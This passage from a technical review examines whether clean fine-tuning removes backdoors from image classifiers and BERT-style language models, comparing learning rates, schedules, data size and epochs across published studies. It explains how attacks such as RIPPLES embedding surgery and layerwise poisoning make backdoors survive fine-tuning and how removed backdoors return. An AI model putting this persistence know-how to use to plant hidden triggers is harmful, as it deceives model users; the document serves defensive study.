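Li and colleagues do not explain this rise and fall. They made sure that ASR began at 99% or more in their other experiments, but not in this one, so part of the initial rise may occur because some lightly poisoned models had weaker backdoors from the start. The vanishing-gradient argument might explain the fall at high poisoning shares. A model that saw mostly poisoned images has learned the clean task from fewer examples, so its loss on clean data is larger and the first clean update moves its weights further. Measuring the gradients could test this.

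*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) offers another reason why light poisoning can be hard to undo. When the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, the network's internal features for triggered images were well separated from those for clean images, and retraining the last layer was enough to break the link to the target label. At 1%, the two kinds of features were mixed together, and retraining the last layer was not enough. Fine-tuning that pushed the features to change worked much better, and the stronger of its two versions lowered ASR by an average of 77.7% compared with earlier fine-tuning. This agrees with the falling part of Li and colleagues' curve but not with the rising part, unless backdoor survival peaks at a very low share of poisoned data.

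Backdoors survived fine-tuning better when Li and colleagues made the triggers more visible by enlarging the BadNets patch, reducing the Blended image's transparency or strengthening the WaNet warp. An attacker therefore has to choose between a trigger that is harder to notice and one that lasts longer.

Backdoors survived for less time when the data shifted more. This also fits the vanishing-gradient argument, because unfamiliar images produce a larger loss. The drifting data therefore helped to remove the backdoors in all of these experiments, and the same learning rates might be less effective on data the model already fits.

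### Three ways to use a downloaded model

Sha and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning in three scenarios, including one where the model has already learned the user's data.

In the encoder scenario, the user downloads an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, and trains a classifier on top of it. The BadEncoder attack makes the encoder give triggered images nearly the same numbers as an image the attacker has chosen. Attackers normally assume that the user will freeze the encoder and train only the classifier. With the encoder frozen, ASR was 99.8% for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and reused on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. When Sha and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder as well, at a learning rate of 0.0003, ASR dropped to 12.7% within one epoch.

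The fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0003 may be high. Sha and colleagues had trained the encoder with Adam, and if they also fine-tuned it with Adam, the rate is 15 times the 2e-5 that is common for BERT. An encoder trained on STL-10 and reused on CIFAR-10 was also not a fair test, because its attack success rate was only 0.2% even when frozen, so there was no working backdoor to remove.

In the transfer scenario, the user downloads a classifier for CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), replaces its last layer and fine-tunes the whole network on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. The attacker's target label no longer exists in the new task, so Sha and colleagues measured how many triggered images were assigned to the same class, whichever it was. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning cut ASR from 94.5% to 37.8% in one epoch, but ASR was still 22.1% after 100 epochs.

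Backdoors are hardest to remove in the standalone scenario, where the user fine-tunes a finished classifier on a clean version of its own training data, which the classifier already fits. Ordinary fine-tuning did poorly here, as expected from the vanishing-gradient argument. For example, a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs. The argument also helps explain why Li and colleagues saw ASR decline steadily with ordinary fine-tuning, since their models had something new to learn in every update.

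### Constant rates and super-fine-tuning

Sha and colleagues varied the constant learning rate in the standalone scenario. Over 100 epochs, ASR remained high at a rate of 0.0001 and fell gradually at 0.001. At 0.1, the backdoor disappeared within one epoch, but clean accuracy also fell.

The learning rate summed over all training steps accounts for most of this pattern. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 256, one epoch takes 196 steps and 100 epochs take 19,600. The sum is about 20 for both 100 epochs at 0.001 and one epoch at 0.1, but only about 2 for 100 epochs at 0.0001. The first two runs weakened the backdoor and the third did not, so the sweep provides no clear evidence that a high rate does anything that a long run at a lower rate cannot.

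A high rate does get there much sooner, and Sha and colleagues designed a schedule, super-fine-tuning, to use high rates without the loss of accuracy. It works as follows:

1. The learning rate starts at a base of 0.0003.
2. It rises in a straight line to a peak of 0.1 and drops back to the base. The high rates are there to remove the backdoor, and the low ones to preserve accuracy.
3. This cycle repeats for ten epochs.
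4. For the remaining epochs the cycles continue with a peak of only 0.001, which is meant to reduce overfitting.

In the standalone scenario, super-fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate of the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 99.8% to 8.1%, with clean accuracy at 93.7%. In the transfer scenario, it lowered the BadNets success rate on CIFAR-10 to 9.6% in three epochs, while ordinary fine-tuning had stalled at 22.1% after 100. It could also leave clean accuracy higher, as with the Input-aware attack, where clean accuracy was 93.7% after 100 epochs of super-fine-tuning, compared with 89.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

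Nearly all of the backdoor removal happens in the early cycles. The learning rate averages about 0.05 over the first ten epochs, so its sum over the training steps in three epochs is more than 25. This is higher than the sum for 100 epochs at a constant rate of 0.001.

It is less certain that 8.1% means the Blended backdoor is gone. Sha and colleagues consider it about what a clean model would give. But a classifier with 93.7% accuracy mislabels 6.3% of images, and if these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the target label would get less than 1% of the images. The overlaid image probably causes some extra errors by itself, and a matched clean control would show how many.

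### Trading data for learning rate

Super-fine-tuning doesn't need the full training set, but it can fail with too little data. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the ASR of Blended to 4.4% with 20% of the data, but ASR stayed at 95.4% with 10%. Sha and colleagues found that raising the first learning-rate peak from 0.1 to 0.3 could make up for the missing data. On CIFAR-100 with 10% of the data, the ASR of Blended was 98.8% with a peak of 0.1 and 0.4% with a peak of 0.3.

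Dataset size may again matter because it changes the number of steps. The first phase always lasts ten epochs, so a tenth of the data means a tenth of the steps at high learning rates. The table gives estimates of the learning rate summed over the steps of that phase, assuming a batch size of 256 and an average rate of half the peak.

| Data | Peak rate | Steps in ten epochs | Summed learning rate | ASR of Blended afterwards |
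|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 1,960 | about 98 | 8.1% (CIFAR-10) |
| 20% | 0.1 | 400 | about 20 | 4.4% (CIFAR-10) |
| 10% | 0.1 | 200 | about 10 | 95.4% (CIFAR-10), 98.8% (CIFAR-100) |
| 10% | 0.3 | 200 | about 30 | 0.4% (CIFAR-100) |

The backdoor survived at a summed learning rate of about 10 and was gone at 20 and above. The abrupt change between 10% and 20% of the data resembles the one Pham and colleagues saw when they doubled the learning rate, and may have the same cause. If the summed rate determines whether the backdoor is removed, a user with 10% of the data could remove it by keeping the peak rate at 0.1 and extending the first phase to 20 or 30 epochs. Sha and colleagues did not report testing this.

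The Blended backdoor's survival after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning may not fit this pattern. If the constant learning rate was 0.001, the summed rate was about 20, the same as in the run with 20% of the data that removed the backdoor. Sha and colleagues say that ordinary fine-tuning used the learning rate of the original training, but their description of the set-up gives that rate as 0.001, while their account of the sweep implies 0.0001. At 0.0001, the sum would be only 2 and the backdoor's survival would be unsurprising. If the rate was 0.001, high rates must have some effect beyond their contribution to the sum.

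For Blended on CIFAR-10, raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. Sha and colleagues therefore recommend a peak of 0.1 for users with plenty of clean data and a higher peak only for those with little.

### One rate, different backdoors

A learning rate that removes one backdoor can leave another almost untouched. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers with eight backdoors at a rate of 0.01, using 5% of the training data. Attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95.0% to 1.5% for BadNets and from 98.3% to 1.7% for Input-aware. After fine-tuning, ASR was 17.1% for WaNet, 74.8% for SSBA, 78.4% for LF (a trigger made of smooth, low-frequency changes) and 96.1% for Blended. Mean clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.3% to 92.1%, so there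 was room for a higher rate.

Wei, Liu and Zha got different results on the same type of network, where Input-aware and WaNet survived fine-tuning along with SSBA. They used all their clean data, while Lin and colleagues used only 5%, so more data doesn't explain the difference. The learning rate or the length of training may explain it. The architecture matters too. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on VGG19-BN, an older design, BadNets ended at 27.6% and WaNet at 5.7%, the reverse of their order on the first network.

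Results also depend on how much accuracy the user is willing to lose. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) built a backdoor that can make a model assign an image to any of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, with a different pattern for each class. They averaged ASR over all the classes. They fine-tuned on 1% of the clean data (about 12,800 images) with a learning rate of 0.0005, and stopped any defence that lowered clean accuracy by more than 2%.

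Under these conditions the backdoor mostly survived. With 2,000 poisoned images, 0.16% of the training set, ASR fell from 80.1% to 70.3%. With 8,000 it fell by only 0.2 points, to 95.5%. The backdoor survived better when more of the training set was poisoned, as it did at low poison shares in Li and colleagues' experiments. Its survival is not surprising, since the original training started at a learning rate of 0.1, 200 times the rate used in fine-tuning.

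Schneider and colleagues then relaxed the 2% limit on the loss of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor as they gave up more clean accuracy, and the trade-off was roughly linear. The limit therefore partly determines how robust the backdoor appears.

This trade-off is consistent with the results of the rise-then-fall schedules, which removed backdoors with little or no final loss of accuracy. Models trained on those schedules may lose accuracy near the peak learning rate and regain it as the rate falls. A rule that stops training as soon as accuracy has dropped by 2% could end such a run near the peak, before accuracy recovers.

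Schneider and colleagues also looked for how much clean data would remove the backdoor completely within the 2% limit. For the model with 2,000 poisoned images, it took about 40% of the training set, or 512,466 images, far more than most users could check by hand. They also doubled the learning rate to 0.001 for this experiment, so comparing it with the 1% run doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

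### How easily a removed backdoor returns

Clean fine-tuning can partly restore a removed backdoor, as in tests of Lin and colleagues' own defence. The defence first identifies the neurons most involved in the backdoor and sets many of their weights to zero. In the four cases where Lin and colleagues measured this stage separately, ASR was zero, but clean accuracy had dropped to between 81% and 83%. To restore accuracy, they then fine-tuned on clean data at four learning rates, with a penalty on large gradients. The averages in the table cover eight attacks.

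| Fine-tuning rate | Mean clean accuracy | Mean ASR | ASR of Blended | ASR of Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.4% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 32.9% |
| 0.01 | 91.7% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 0.001 | 92.5% | 7.1% | 15.2% | 10.8% |
| 0.0001 | 91.8% | 15.4% | 29.3% | 21.1% |

This experiment measures the return of a backdoor rather than its removal, because ASR was close to zero before fine-tuning began. A rise to 2% may be due to ordinary mistakes, but 29% for Blended at the lowest rate is too high for them to explain. The clean data contained no triggers, so information about the backdoor must have remained in the weights that the first stage did not change. A plausible explanation is that small steps repair the network by reusing what remains of its old connections, including some that served the backdoor, while larger steps move it further from its old state.

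The pattern does not hold at a learning rate of 0.1. Mean accuracy is lowest at this rate, and the model with the Trojan backdoor has an ASR of 32.9% and an accuracy of 73.8%. Some of that ASR may come from damage to the model rather than from the backdoor. Lin and colleagues' results do not include a matched clean control for each rate, so the two effects cannot be separated.

Sha and colleagues tested more directly for traces of a backdoor by poisoning their fine-tuned models again with the same trigger. Fine-tuning had lowered the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 7.3%. When they trained this model on data that was 10% poisoned, its ASR returned to 93.5% after two epochs. A model that had never had the backdoor took seven epochs to reach a similar ASR. The fine-tuned model therefore still contained something that made the backdoor easier to learn.

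The contrast was similar with a smaller poison share of 1%. The clean model took 15 epochs to reach an ASR of 81.9%, while models that had gone through one of the defences passed that level in three to six epochs.

After three epochs of training with 0.1% of the data poisoned, a super-fine-tuned model had an ASR of only 2.3%, compared with 76.3% for a model treated with Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that singles out suspicious training examples and trains against them. Super-fine-tuning also reduced how much the model memorised individual training images. An attack that guesses whether a given image was in the training set was right 61.8% of the time before super-fine-tuning and 56.9% afterwards, where chance is 50%.

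Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran a similar test with far less poisoned data. They took models that five specialised defences had cleaned to a low ASR and trained them for five epochs on 1,000 images. The number of images carrying the trigger was less than 1% of the number the attacker had originally used. ASR rose quickly for all five defences, by about 82 points on average for one that prunes neurons and about 85 for feature shift tuning. Clean models given the same training kept a low ASR. The later results from Zhu, Wei and colleagues on three defences are consistent with this.

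One type of cleaned model kept a low ASR even after the extra training. Min and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning backdoored models on images that carried the real trigger and the correct labels. An ordinary user could not do this, because it requires knowing the trigger, but the result shows that a more lasting removal is possible.

To find out why, Min and colleagues compared how far the cleaned models were from the backdoored model along a path in weight space. The models that resisted re-poisoning were further away. The others had a low ASR but were still close enough for a few training steps on poisoned data to restore the backdoor. Min and colleagues then built a defence that uses a reconstructed trigger to find the direction of the path and pushes the weights further along it. This made the cleaned models harder to re-poison.

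If distance from the backdoored weights protects a model, a higher learning rate should leave less of the backdoor to recover. The super-fine-tuned models responded slowly to a poison share of 0.1%, which is consistent with this. But moving the weights farther helps only if they move away from the backdoor, and clean data alone are not enough to identify that direction. One could test the effect directly by fine-tuning copies of the same backdoored model at several learning rates until all had the same low ASR, then counting the epochs of re-poisoning each copy needs to regain the backdoor.

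## Learning-rate experiments on pretrained text models

Kurita and colleagues found that raising the learning rate from 2e-5 to 5e-5 cut the success rate of their strongest attack from 100% to 65%, so the trigger still worked on most sentences. Papers on text backdoors usually cite them for the claim that a higher learning rate removes a backdoor, which is stronger than their results support.

### The original hyperparameter test

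Their strongest attack, RIPPLES, makes a backdoor harder to forget in two ways. It adds a penalty during poisoning whenever the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss point in opposing directions. It also performs "embedding surgery" before poisoning, replacing the embedding of "cf" (the list of numbers that represents the word in the model) with the average embedding of ten words typical of positive reviews, such as "great" and "excellent". Fine-tuning hardly changes this new embedding because "cf" is rare.

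By default, the user fine-tunes BERT for three epochs with Adam, a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 32. The table shows the SST-2 results when Kurita and colleagues changed these settings.

| Change from the default | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.3% |
| Weight decay of 1e-5 | 100% | 91.3% |
| SGD instead of Adam | 100% | 91.4% |
| Batch size 8 | 99.7% | 91.4% |
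| Learning rate 5e-5 | 65.0% | 90.1% |
| Learning rate 5e-5 and batch size 8 | 63.1% | 90.7% |

Only the learning rate made a clear difference. Kurita and colleagues write that the smaller batch also weakened the attack, but a drop of 0.3 points is too small to mean much. The weight decay and SGD runs were weak tests, because a weight decay of 1e-5 is 10,000 times smaller than the typical value for large language models, and the SGD run apparently kept the learning rate of 2e-5, which is very low for SGD.

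These results don't fit the idea that the summed learning rate determines whether the backdoor survives. The smaller batch raises the sum more than the higher rate does, but it left the backdoor intact, while the higher rate cut ASR by 35 points. Making both changes cut ASR by only two points more than the higher rate alone. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so more of the extra movement may cancel out. Still, the size of individual steps seems to matter here beyond its effect on the sum.

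Another possible explanation is a mismatch between the attacker's learning rate and the user's. The attacker had poisoned the model at 2e-5, so the backdoor might have been adapted to fine-tuning at that rate. Kurita and colleagues tested this by also poisoning a model at 5e-5, the user's rate. Matching the rates didn't help the attacker. After fine-tuning with a batch size of 8, ASR was 60.2%, compared with 63.1% for the model poisoned at 2e-5.

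How the attacker inserted the backdoor mattered more. The next table compares three methods under the default settings and under the harsher combination of a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 8. BadNet, the text counterpart of the BadNets image attack, trains the model on poisoned data. RIPPLe adds the gradient penalty, and RIPPLES adds both the penalty and embedding surgery. The second task is detecting toxic language.

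| Model | SST-2, default | SST-2, harsher | Toxicity, default | Toxicity, harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean BERT | 4.2% | 6.3% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| BadNet | 100% | 39.5% | 99.2% | 56.7% |
| RIPPLe | 100% | 50.5% | 100% | 64.2% |
| RIPPLES | 100% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

All three methods look equally strong at the default learning rate, and differences appear only under harsher fine-tuning. The task matters too. RIPPLES lost more than a third of its ASR on film reviews but none on toxic language, perhaps partly because Kurita and colleagues inserted three trigger words into each toxic message and only one into each review.

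They conclude that fine-tuning at a learning rate close to the point where the loss diverges can be an effective countermeasure. But an ASR of 63%, against a floor of 6%, shows that the backdoor was not removed, and the harsher settings also lowered the accuracy of clean BERT by two points. The approach also requires room to raise the rate, and in their spam-detection experiments the loss diverged at any rate above 2e-5.

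### A sweep up to 1e-4

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, measured attack success rate over a wider range of learning rates. They suspected that earlier backdoors were easy to erase because those backdoors sat mostly in BERT's upper layers, which fine-tuning changes most. Ordinary poisoning computes the loss from the last layer's output. Their layerwise attack also attaches the classifier to the output of every earlier layer and adds up the losses, so the lower layers learn to react to the trigger too.

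All the backdoors were inserted at a learning rate of 2e-5, and the models were then fine-tuned on SST-2 for three epochs with a batch size of 32. BadNet, RIPPLe and the layerwise attack all remained effective when the fine-tuning rate was also 2e-5. The backdoors began to weaken at 5e-5, and by 7e-5 the attack success rates of BadNet and RIPPLe were below 50%. The layerwise backdoor held up best as the rate increased. The sweep stopped at 1e-4 because the models no longer fitted the task properly at higher rates.

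Li, Song and colleagues give 2e-5 to 5e-5 as the normal range for fine-tuning BERT. Fine-tuning at 2e-5 would therefore leave all three backdoors in place, and 5e-5 would only begin to weaken them. Removing even the two weaker backdoors takes a rate above this range, which few users would choose without a special reason.

The results at 1e-4 also show how much of the layerwise backdoor was left:

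| Model fine-tuned on SST-2 at 1e-4 | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean BERT | 8.9% | 92.5% |
| BadNet | 12.0% | 90.4% |
| RIPPLe | 18.0% | 91.0% |
| Layerwise attack | 56.5% | 89.5% |

Li, Song and colleagues describe the layerwise backdoor as still effective at a learning rate of 1e-4, but it now fails on more than 40% of triggered sentences. BadNet's attack success rate is only three points above the control's. The control reaches 92.5% accuracy, so 1e-4 doesn't by itself ruin BERT on this task. The backdoored models score up to three points lower after the same fine-tuning, so the gap comes from the poisoning or from how the poisoned weights respond to fine-tuning.

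To see where the backdoor survived, they tried to predict the label from each layer of the fine-tuned model. The lower layers of the layerwise model still reacted strongly to the trigger, and the effect faded only in the top few. The lower layers of a RIPPLe model reacted little. This supports their explanation, but it also means that ASR at the output can fall while the backdoor remains largely intact in the lower layers.

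ASR can also depend on how many times testers insert the trigger. Li, Song and colleagues poisoned models with SST-2 data and fine-tuned them at 1e-4 on IMDB film reviews, which average 230 words. With one trigger per review, BadNet's ASR was 11.0%, close to the clean control's 8.6%, so the backdoor seemed to be gone. With ten triggers, its ASR was 37.0%. The layerwise attack's ASR rose from 15.0% with one trigger to 55.7% with ten. There was no control with ten triggers, and adding nonsense words to a review may cause some errors by itself, but increases this large suggest that fine-tuning had weakened the backdoors without removing them.

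The same learning rate can also have different effects on different datasets. In the spam experiments, all at 5e-5, BadNet's ASR ranged from 2.0% to 82.1% depending on which of two email collections the attacker and the user had. These runs included the Enron emails, on which Kurita and colleagues saw training diverge above 2e-5, but the models here reached clean F1 scores (a measure that balances missed spam against false alarms) of 98% to 99%. The rate at which training breaks down evidently depends on the rest of the set-up, so a user who wants to fine-tune just below that rate has to find it by trial.

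### A similar transition in a newer kind of model

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) found a similar transition between learning rates of 3e-5 and 1e-4 for backdoors in models that reason through internal vectors instead of written words. After 25 epochs of clean fine-tuning, ASR was still at least 99% at 1e-5 and 3e-5. At 1e-4, it was between 0% and 69%, depending on the weight decay, and clean accuracy stayed at 99% or 100%. The models handled the task almost perfectly throughout, so accuracy on it might not reveal damage to other abilities.

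At a constant rate, 25 epochs at 3e-5 have the same summed learning rate as 7.5 epochs at 1e-4. If only the sum mattered, the backdoor should still have been intact 7.5 epochs into the runs at 1e-4. Measuring ASR at that point would be a simple way to separate the effect of large steps from that of long training.

### A watermark that withstands higher rates

*Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports a sweep in which the learning rate had almost no effect. The paper uses a backdoor to prove who made a model. If someone fine-tunes the model and presents it as their own, the original developer can query it with a secret trigger and check whether it gives the expected label.

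They insert the watermark in three steps:

1. They fine-tune BERT on clean data similar to what a user might have.
2. They train this model on triggered examples, but update only the embeddings of the trigger words.
3. They copy those embeddings into the original BERT and release it. All its other weights are unchanged.

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked model on SST-2 at learning rates of 5e-6, 1e-5, 2e-5, 1e-4 and 1e-3, with batch sizes from 8 to 128. The watermark covered several tasks at once, and its trigger was a combination of common words ("green idea nose elephant joke"). At learning rates up to 1e-4, neither learning rate nor batch size had much effect on how often the trigger worked. At 1e-3, the model failed to converge.

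Even at the default rate of 2e-5, the trigger worked on only about 80% of SST-2 examples, so the result is that a fairly strong backdoor stayed fairly strong. It also comes from a single dataset, and other experiments in the same paper show that this kind of watermark can disappear without any increase in the rate. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a watermark for a single task on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs from many genres, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to 6.95% at the default rate. It did not collapse on SNLI, a dataset of similar size for the same task. They suggest that the wider variety of text in MNLI leads fine-tuning to a different optimum.

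### Why the watermark behaved differently

The range of learning rates tested probably doesn't explain why the watermark survived. Gu and colleagues tested nothing between 2e-5 and 1e-4, where the other backdoors faded, but they did test 1e-4. That rate nearly removed BadNet in the layerwise experiments but didn't do the same to the watermark, so the watermark would presumably survive at 5e-5 as well.

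The type of trigger doesn't explain much either. Li, Song and colleagues also tried a combined trigger, "cf bb", that works only when both parts are present. On SST-2 at a learning rate of 1e-4, its ASR was 54.5%, against 56.5% for a single word. Combined triggers did much better on spam (72.4% against 48.4% in one comparison). But in Gu and colleagues' tests on SST-2 at the default learning rate, a combination of common words was weaker than a rare word (80.0% against 94.0%).

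There is better evidence that the insertion method affects whether a backdoor survives. In the layerwise experiments, changing the method raised ASR from 12.0% to 56.5% at a learning rate of 1e-4, with the same model, dataset and fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar contrast in newer language models. After later fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, BadNet backdoors had nearly disappeared, while BadEdit and P-Trojan backdoors persisted almost completely.

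The watermark's method puts the whole backdoor into a few embeddings. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) compared this approach with ordinary poisoning. When the attacker trained all of BERT's weights, the embedding of an inserted trigger word moved only about 0.01 further than those of other words. When the attacker trained only the embeddings, the difference was almost 0.1. Clean fine-tuning mainly updates a word's embedding when the word occurs in the data, so a backdoor stored in the embeddings of rare words is fairly well protected. But rarity can't fully explain this protection, because words like "idea" and "joke" occur in film reviews.

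Kurita and colleagues' tests of embedding surgery suggest another reason. With surgery alone and no poisoned training, ASR was 38.6% under the harsher settings, about the same as for BadNet (39.5%). The altered embedding of "cf" resembles that of a strongly positive word, and fine-tuning a sentiment classifier, even at a higher learning rate, teaches it that positive words indicate positive reviews. The clean task may therefore maintain the connection that the backdoor uses, whereas nothing in the clean data does so for a BadNet model.

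It is less clear that the watermark works this way. Gu and colleagues found that a trigger embedding trained only on news topics worked on 95.8% of SST-2 examples, slightly better than one trained on film reviews (92.0%). An embedding trained to represent "sport" should not also represent "positive". Perhaps it disrupts the rest of the sentence so much that the classifier defaults to one label, which happened to be the target. A more direct test of the insertion method would insert the same trigger into several BERT models by different methods, then fine-tune them all over the same range of learning rates.

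### When the new data contain the poison

These experiments all concern inherited backdoors. The learning rate has the opposite effect when the model is clean and the user's own dataset is poisoned. Zhu, Qin and colleagues studied this case with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022).

In these experiments, training on a partly poisoned dataset goes through two stages. The model first learns the main task, which most of the examples demonstrate. It learns the link between the trigger and the target label only later, because that link appears in a minority of examples. Stopping between the two stages gives a model that performs well on the task and mostly ignores the trigger.

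Training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate can stop training before the model learns a backdoor trigger. Zhu, Qin and colleagues compared 10, 2 and 1 epochs, then kept 10 epochs and varied the learning rate from 2e-5 down to 5e-7. They tested inserted-word and sentence-structure triggers on three datasets, covering SST-2, news topics and hate speech. In most cases, both methods substantially lowered the attack success rate (ASR) and hardly affected clean accuracy. However, ASR stayed high for the sentence-structure trigger on news topics. They suspect that rewriting a news item into the required structure changes it so much that the model learns the trigger early, along with the main task.

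They point out that training at a high learning rate for a few epochs is roughly equivalent to training at a low rate for many, which is again the idea that the summed learning rate matters. For example, ten epochs at 1e-6 add up to half as much as one epoch at 2e-5. The idea is more plausible here than in Kurita and colleagues' experiment, because the poisoned examples keep pushing the weights in a consistent direction, so the sum limits how much of the backdoor the model can learn.

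When a model inherits a backdoor, its weights already connect the trigger to the label. Clean training removes the backdoor only if it changes the weights enough to break that connection. Lowering the learning rate or training for less time as a precaution makes removal less likely. In the layerwise experiments, a learning rate of 2e-5 left every backdoor working, and the watermark survived at 5e-6.

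The two recommendations conflict for a user who trusts neither the downloaded model nor the dataset, because a high rate may weaken a backdoor already in the model but also makes it easier for the model to learn one from the data. Raising the rate to remove an inherited backdoor makes sense only if the user has good reason to believe the new data are clean.

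## Experiments that vary dataset size and number of epochs

Users who don't want to risk a high learning rate can fine-tune on more data or for more epochs instead. Both add training steps, so they should have similar effects if only the number of steps matters. The most direct comparison on a text model seems to contradict this. Backdoors in BERT disappeared when the fine-tuning set was large enough, but over 25 epochs of fine-tuning they weakened only a little and then stopped weakening.

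### More reviews or more epochs

In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in BERT without choosing a target label. BERT adds a special token to the start of each text, and classifiers usually read only that token's output vector. The researchers trained BERT to give this vector a fixed value whenever a trigger was present, while keeping its outputs on ordinary text close to those of an untouched copy. A classifier built on this model receives nearly the same vector for every triggered text, so it gives them all the same label, which depends on the fine-tuning.

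Researchers put nine triggers into one model, including "serendipity", "Don Quixote", the nonsense word "uw" and an angry-face emoticon. Then they fine-tuned it to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using between 1,000 and 512,000 reviews.

In this experiment, they counted how many times a tester has to insert the trigger into a review before the label flips, and averaged this over the test reviews, rather than measuring ASR. A value of 1 means a single insertion is always enough, and higher values mean a weaker backdoor. They chose this measure because one trigger word can have little effect in a long text. The count can't be converted into ASR. When they tested a rival attack, one trigger needed 4.38 insertions on average and had an ASR of 98.7%, while another needed 4.05 and had an ASR of 31.6%. One likely reason is that they put the trigger at the start of the text when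 measuring ASR, but at random positions when counting insertions.

With small fine-tuning sets, most triggers stayed about as effective as before. With 128,000 reviews, most had begun to weaken, and "serendipity" and the emoticon had largely stopped working, while other triggers still worked. Shen, Ji and colleagues describe the attack as neutralized at 512,000 reviews. Few users had that much labelled data. About three-quarters of the text-classification datasets that Shen, Ji and colleagues found on Hugging Face, a public hub for models and datasets, had fewer than 100,000 examples.

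In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the same backdoored model for 25 epochs and tested it after each one. The number of insertions needed rose during the early epochs and then settled, apart from a jump at the 12th epoch for some triggers. Clean accuracy passed 94% in the first epoch and stayed between 94% and 95%. They conclude that extra epochs don't cause severe forgetting, because the model has already converged and repeated reviews add no information, whereas new reviews keep changing the model.

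### The two series may differ in length

That conclusion assumes that the 25-epoch run was long enough to compare with the runs on large datasets. Shen, Ji and colleagues don't give the size of that run's training set, but their default was 8,000 reviews, so the model probably processed 200,000 reviews in total, counting repeats. They also don't say how many epochs the runs in the other series lasted, so the table shows the totals for two plausible numbers of epochs.

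| Fine-tuning set | Reviews processed in 1 epoch | Reviews processed in 3 epochs | State of the backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 64,000 | 192,000 | Most triggers little changed |
| 128,000 | 128,000 | 384,000 | Some triggers largely forgotten |
| 512,000 | 512,000 | 1,536,000 | Neutralized |
| 8,000, for 25 epochs | 200,000 in all | 200,000 in all | Early weakening, then level |

The paper's main claim about epochs depends on how many epochs the runs in the size series lasted, which it doesn't report. If they lasted three epochs, which is usual for BERT, the 25-epoch run was about as long as the one on 64,000 reviews. Most triggers survived both runs, so the number of steps could explain both results. If the runs in the size series lasted one epoch, the 25-epoch run was longer than the one on 128,000 reviews, which had already erased some triggers. In that case, repeated reviews were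 less effective than new ones.

### Why the epoch curve levelled off

The number of steps can't explain the shape of the 25-epoch curve, because steps accumulated at the same pace throughout while the weakening stopped.

Shen, Ji and colleagues attribute this to the model having nothing left to learn from the same reviews. Vanishing gradients could be the cause. A model with 94% to 95% accuracy on unseen reviews would misclassify more than 25,000 in a single pass through 512,000, and those errors produce large gradients. A set of 8,000 would include only 400 to 500 such errors, and after several epochs the model has probably memorized most of them. New examples would then matter because they keep the loss up, not because they contain anything about the backdoor.

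A record of the training loss could test this. If the loss was close to zero by the time the triggers stopped weakening, the gradients had probably vanished. Clean accuracy doesn't help, because it was flat from the first epoch, well before the triggers stopped weakening.

A falling learning rate would produce the same shape. Shen, Ji and colleagues don't report the rate, the schedule or the optimizer, but a linear decay to zero is common for BERT. With that schedule over 25 epochs, the last ten epochs would account for only 16% of the summed learning rate, and the last five for 4%. The weights would barely move towards the end even if the reviews still produced large gradients. The jump at the 12th epoch suggests the weights were still moving about halfway through, but that would be true with or without a decay.

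One way to separate these explanations would be to fine-tune one copy on 8,000 reviews for 64 epochs and another on 512,000 reviews for one epoch. Both would process 512,000 reviews, counting repeats, and a constant learning rate would rule out the schedule as a cause. If the triggers survived only in the first copy, new examples would have an effect that the number of steps can't explain.

Such a test would need several random samples of reviews, because results for individual triggers are erratic. With 8,000 reviews, "Don Quixote" needed nearly twice as many insertions as the emoticon, but with 16,000 the emoticon needed far more. Shen, Ji and colleagues suggest that different reviews pushed the weights in different directions. They averaged over ten runs in some other experiments but don't mention repeated runs for this series, so the order in which triggers disappeared may be partly due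 to chance.

### Whether common trigger words wear out faster

A larger dataset also contains more correctly labeled occurrences of each trigger word, which is why Kurita and colleagues preferred rare words. To test whether frequency matters, Shen, Ji and colleagues used nine ordinary words that occurred between 128 and 40,124 times in 8,000 reviews.

The trigger word's frequency made no consistent difference. The most common trigger, "the", needed 1.72 insertions after fine-tuning, and the rarest, "useful", needed 3.46. The model had apparently learned to react to an unusual number of "the"s, since a few in a normal review didn't set off the backdoor.

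Words that matter for the task behaved differently. In a second model, the neutral word "can" needed 2.13 insertions, while "great" needed 8.40 and "bad" needed 14.8. Among the sentiment words, the more common ones also lost more of their strength:

| Trigger | Occurrences in the fine-tuning set | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|
| great | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| love | 1,303 | 4.75 |
| best | 1,215 | 3.20 |
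| bad | 931 | 14.8 |
| waste | 536 | 4.32 |
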